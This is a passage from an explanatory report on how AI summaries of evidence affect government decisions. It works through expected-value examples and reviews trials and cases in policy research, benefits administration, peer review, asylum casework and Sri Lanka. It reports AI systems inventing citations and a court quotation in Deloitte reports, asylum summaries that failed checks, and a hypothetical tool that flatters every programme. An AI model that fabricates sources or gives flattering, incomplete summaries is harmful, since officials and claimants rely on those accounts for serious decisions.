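She also needs enough time to form a view and the authority to change the text. Fourie and colleagues similarly write that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. If a synthesis arrives at noon for a meeting at three, the analyst whose name is on it can take the blame for a mistake but can't really explain the conclusion. The manager who set that deadline is at least as responsible as she is. An office can check for this problem by occasionally asking analysts to defend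 a brief's main conclusion without the draft in front of them.

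## What happens to the decisions

A brief can contain errors that nobody catches and still lead to the right decision. An error harms the decision only if the ministry would have chosen differently without it, and the harm then depends on how much was at stake.

### How a distorted summary changes a choice

Suppose a national tutoring programme costs 10 million, and returns benefits worth 25 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance that it works is $p$, the expected result in millions is

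$$25p - 10$$

An official who reads the trials carefully puts the chance at 30%, because many pupils dropped out and all the schools were rural. The expected result is a loss of 2.5 million, so the ministry should reject the programme. Another official reads only an AI summary, which leaves out the drop-out and the setting, and puts the chance at 60%. She expects a gain of 5 million and recommends funding. If the ministry takes her advice, it can still expect to lose 2.5 million, because the summary doesn't change how likely the programme is to work.

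The programme breaks even at a chance of 40%. An error changes the decision only if it moves the official's estimate across that point.

| Chance after a careful reading | Chance after the summary | Decision | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | Fund either way | None |
| 10% | 35% | Reject either way | None |
| 39% | 41% | Changes to funding | 0.25 million |
| 30% | 60% | Changes to funding | 2.5 million |
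| 60% | 30% | Changes to rejection | 5 million |

The error in the first row is as large as the one in the fourth, but it does no harm because the ministry would have funded the programme anyway. The last row shows the most harmful mistake and the one people are least likely to notice, since nobody evaluates a programme that never started. Summaries that overgeneralise or drop caveats will mostly cause errors like the one in the fourth row. A summary that reports a gain as a loss could cause the error in the last row.

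Even an error that leaves the vote unchanged can do damage later. A ministry that puts a programme's chance of working at 80% instead of 50% may skip the pilot and start in every school at once.

Some decisions also depend very little on evidence. If the minister promised tutoring in an election campaign, she will probably fund it whatever the brief says, so the quality of the synthesis makes little difference.

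### A late review or none

A careful human review is better than an AI synthesis with errors if both are ready on the same day. But if reviews take more than a year and the budget vote is next month, a ministry can't have the human review in time.

Suppose that officials with no synthesis would give the programme a 50% chance. They would fund it and expect a gain of 2.5 million. Now suppose they get a synthesis with a favourable or unfavourable verdict, and follow it. If the verdict is right with probability $a$, whether or not the programme works, the expected result in millions is

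$$0.5a \times 15 - 0.5(1-a) \times 10 = 12.5a - 5$$

In this example, funding a programme that works brings a net gain of 15 million, and funding one that doesn't loses 10 million. The expected gain is 6.25 million with a human review that is right 90% of the time, and 5 million with an AI synthesis that is right 80% of the time. If the human review arrives after the vote, the ministry's expected gain is only 2.5 million, the same as with no synthesis. The AI synthesis is worse than none only if it is right less than 60% of the time.

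The ministry could also postpone the vote. Waiting for the human review would make sense if the delay cost less than 1.25 million.

These figures assume that the synthesis is wrong equally often in both directions. The next table adds a tool that rates every programme as promising, and officials who start out more doubtful. The results are in millions.

| Advice at the time of the vote | Officials start at 50% | Officials start at 30% |
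|---|---|---|
| None, or a review that arrives later | 2.5 | 0 |
| AI synthesis, right 80% of the time | 5 | 2.2 |
| Human review, right 90% of the time | 6.25 | 3.35 |
| AI synthesis that is always favourable | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Officials who start at 50% would have funded the programme anyway, so the flattering tool neither helps nor harms them. Those who start at 30% would have rejected it, but the tool leads them to drop their justified caution. The same AI system could therefore improve decisions in one ministry and worsen them in another.

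All these accuracy rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI syntheses give the right verdict on whole programmes. Officials without a synthesis also rarely decide with no information. They may ask a colleague, remember one famous trial or listen to a company that sells tutoring, and these sources have their own biases.

### Tests in policy research

Researchers can't judge a single funding decision by its outcome, because a programme with only a 30% chance of working may still work. They would have to follow many decisions, or ask experts who have seen all the evidence whether each choice was reasonable. Most studies instead measure something that comes before the decision, such as the hours spent on a review or how highly people rate it.

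*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) is an early comparison from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy. Two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects UK growth and productivity, one without AI and the other with ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two literature search tools. They did the work from January to March 2024, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

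The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the one done without AI took 117.75. The researcher using AI spent 33 fewer hours analysing the studies and writing them up, and seven fewer on the search, but four more selecting studies. Revisions also took almost nine hours longer, because the government departments that had requested the reviews thought the AI-assisted first draft was weaker.

Egan and colleagues judged the two final reviews similar in quality, but a minister could have drawn different advice from them. Only four studies appeared in both reviews, out of 20 in one and 22 in the other. Each review had three conclusions, two of which were on similar themes to those in the other review. The third conclusion in the human review was about helping firms buy complementary services such as training, while the third in the AI-assisted review was advice to manufacturers to adopt robotics.

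The two reviews could disagree even when they identified the same theme. Under "cost barriers", the human review found that larger firms are better able to afford new technology. The AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. The first finding suggests subsidies for small firms, whereas the second suggests they may need less help.

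One researcher used AI and one did not, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to AI. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that two people without AI might have differed just as much. The senior staff who assessed the drafts also knew which one involved AI, and several were more suspicious of it for that reason.

A larger test covers newer tools and more varied work. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, describe a pilot in K4DD, a programme that writes rapid evidence reviews for the UK foreign ministry. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers tried a chatbot, an AI research assistant and a systematic review tool on 19 reports, most of them based on six days of work. They then rated how easy the tool was to use and how much it helped to answer the question:

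| Rating | Reports |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 |
| Tolerable | 1 |
| Superficial | 11 |
| No use | 3 |

The researchers were happier with speed than with quality. Of their comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative, compared with 22% and 28% for quality. They found the tools most useful at the start, for getting to know a topic. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar view in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*. Eleven policy researchers saw another system, which uses a language model to find themes in online discussions, as a quick, rough input to their work.

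The K4DD rules partly explain the modest result. Researchers could not upload documents to the tools, for legal and confidentiality reasons, and could not use AI to write review text. They therefore couldn't use AI for much of the analysis and writing, where it had saved the most time in the earlier comparison. The questions were also difficult, often on new or politically sensitive topics with little research.

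The tools have changed a lot since then. Avis and colleagues cite Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed for a literature review did not exist. Two years later, Haman and Školník repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. It found real and influential papers, and they reversed their advice against using ChatGPT.

The research assistant in the K4DD pilot favoured highly cited papers, typically by academics in richer countries. This bias could affect decisions even if a tool invents nothing. For example, a ministry in Malawi that asked about tutoring might get an accurate summary of American trials but miss a local evaluation that would have changed its decision. The pilot didn't track how the foreign ministry used the reports, so it can't show whether AI changed officials' decisions.

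### Trials in benefits and peer review

Researchers have run randomised trials in other areas where people judge evidence. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested an AI aid for examiners who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the examiner sends them follow-up questions. The aid suggests topics and drafts the questions, and the examiner edits them.

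Eight examiners worked on past claims, alternating between weeks with the aid and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. All eight found the aid useful and six said they would use it regularly, so an office that surveyed only its staff would have concluded that the aid was a success. But it saved only four seconds per draft on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and quality reviewers who compared the drafts without knowing which ones involved AI had no clear preference.

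The choice of comparison also mattered. The reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions examiners had sent when the claims first came in, by 54% to 31%, with the rest ties. This result is based on only 90 comparisons and could be due to chance. But the reviewers also preferred the drafts that examiners wrote without AI in the trial to the old questions, by 56% to 26%. The examiners in the trial may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching. If Colorado had compared the AI drafts only with its old files, it would have credited the AI with improvements that examiners also made without it. An evidence office could make this mistake by comparing its new AI-assisted reviews with rushed ones from last year.

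Magesh and colleagues found no sign of overreliance. Examiners used the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the edited versions were better than the unedited ones. This is more encouraging than the experiments in which people followed wrong answers, but the trial measured something different, since it did not plant errors and count how many the examiners caught. The examiners were also fairly experienced and had the claim in front of them.

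The aid may help weaker examiners more. Two examiners whose drafts without it were worse than their colleagues' wrote clearly better questions with it. Both had said in a survey that it often showed them new topics. If the same held for evidence work, AI might bring a weak analyst's brief closer to a strong one's. But the result depends on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

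The state's data had to stay on its own systems, so the trial used a small open-weight model. A newer model might do better. The trial also assessed the questions, not the final decisions on benefits.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did measure real decisions, those of reviewers choosing papers for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. One policy barred reviewers from using language models. The other let them use models to understand a paper or polish their text, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,686 to the first and left the other 15,191 under the second.

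The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. With this many papers, the true difference in acceptance rates is unlikely to be more than about three percentage points. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing them rated them very slightly higher, partly because of their length.

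Some reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one use that it prohibited. If people answered honestly, use still differed greatly between the two policies, since 91.5% of those under the looser policy reported using a language model.

The experiment is good evidence that allowing limited help from AI made little difference to how many papers the conference accepted. It is weaker evidence on whether the conference accepted the right papers, because the acceptance rate would not change if AI led reviewers to accept 50 weak papers and reject 50 strong ones.

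A policy brief also has fewer safeguards than the conference's review process. The conference expected its reviewers to read each paper in full. Several people reviewed each one, and a senior reviewer weighed their views before making a recommendation, so one reviewer's error might not affect the result. A minister may have a single brief on tutoring, written by an analyst who has read only a summary.

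### Reports with invented references

AI errors have reached governments in publicly known cases. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of roughly A$440,000 for a report to the country's employment department. The report examined a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. According to the Associated Press, Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney had found that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system.

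The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This could mean the errors were harmless because the recommendations depended on other work, or that nobody reconsidered the recommendations after removing some of the evidence for them. Rudge argued that the invented quotation misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

The following month, a Canadian news site, The Independent, reported false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for almost C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan.

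These cases are weak evidence of how often AI errors change decisions. People outside government found them by looking up the references, and it is easy to prove that a paper doesn't exist. Leaving out relevant evidence could do far more damage, but such omissions would probably never make the news.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses AI summaries in thousands of individual decisions. Its main tool summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can be more than 50 pages long, for the official who decides the claim. The transcript is case evidence (one person's account of what happened to them) rather than research evidence, but the example is still relevant because the official may rely on the summary to make a serious decision.

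The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot that ran in two phases between May and October 2024. Officials with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. Quality assessors checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions, so the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

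However, specialists had checked every summary before officials saw it and had removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot can't show what officials do with a bad summary. The groups were also small, with 334 logged cases in one and 95 in the other.

The evaluators interviewed 11 officials to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but people are poor judges of what influences their decisions, as the experiment with shoppers showed. The summaries in the pilot also had no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage.

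The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, then collected ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to information requests, and published its findings that October in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of them (22%) failed. The specialists took 56 summaries to a second stage, where 30 failed.

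These failure rates are worrying but hard to interpret. The Open Rights Group could not establish what counted as a failure, so the rise from 9% to 22% may partly reflect a stricter test. It is also unclear how the specialists chose the summaries. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 17% and 28%. A 22% failure rate across the estimated 70,000 cases in those months would mean more than 15,000 faulty summaries. The specialists checked about 0.3% of the total, so they could correct very few of the failures.

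Nobody outside the Home Office knows how many of these summaries changed a decision. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes the department as saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". These safeguards protect claimants from a faulty summary only if caseworkers also read the transcript.

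Claimants are best able to spot a mistake, but the Open Rights Group found that they aren't told when AI summarises their case. Illingworth adds that claimants can correct the interview record but can't see the summary. Evidence offices could avoid this problem with fairly little effort by sending an AI summary of an evaluation to the people who wrote the evaluation.

A second Home Office tool is closer to evidence synthesis. It searches and summarises the department's information on conditions and policy for particular countries. In its pilot, it saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and again the evaluators found no effect on decision quality. But the Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has no quality check on the text this tool generates. Unlike an error in an interview summary, which affects one claim, an error in a country summary could affect many.

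The Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools save time overall. Since April 2026, the monthly average of initial asylum decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. These figures show that saving minutes on one task doesn't guarantee faster decisions. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the slowdown, because staffing, policy and the mix of claims may also have changed.

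More information may emerge. Bot Mutiny reports that the official inspector of borders and immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for details while planning next year's inspections, though the inspector has not confirmed an investigation. For now, outsiders have limited access to the evidence. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled that the Home Office could withhold requested information about the evaluation of its pilots.

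### A trial with policymakers in Sri Lanka

*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is the registration of a randomised trial in Sri Lanka with about 60 middle-ranking and senior officials who draft or review policy documents. Half will get access to an AI tool that searches a library of Sri Lankan policy documents and evaluation reports from international agencies, answers questions about them, and links its main findings to the sources.

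The plan gives officials access from September 2026 to September 2027, and the trial ends in January 2028. The main outcomes come from a questionnaire about officials' attitudes to using evidence and their views on AI tools, with a single question about their own use of evidence. As a secondary outcome, researchers will code how far policy documents draw on research.

Coding the documents may be the most useful part, because it doesn't depend on what officials say about themselves. If officials with the tool cite more evaluations in their policy papers, that would be direct evidence that AI can bring neglected research into government. This would be a benefit, because many evaluations go unread.

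With 30 people in each group, however, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect of about 0.73 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average official with the tool above roughly 77% of those without it. The trial could miss a smaller but still worthwhile improvement. The two groups may also become more alike during the year, because colleagues can share what they find and officials without the tool can use an ordinary chatbot.

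More evidence in a document doesn't always mean a better decision. An official might cite five evaluations of tutoring and overstate the findings of all five, or add them to support a choice the minister has already made. The trial's registered outcomes don't include whether officials describe the studies accurately, catch the tool's errors or make better recommendations. The trial could therefore show that AI gets more research into policy papers, but not that the policies are better.
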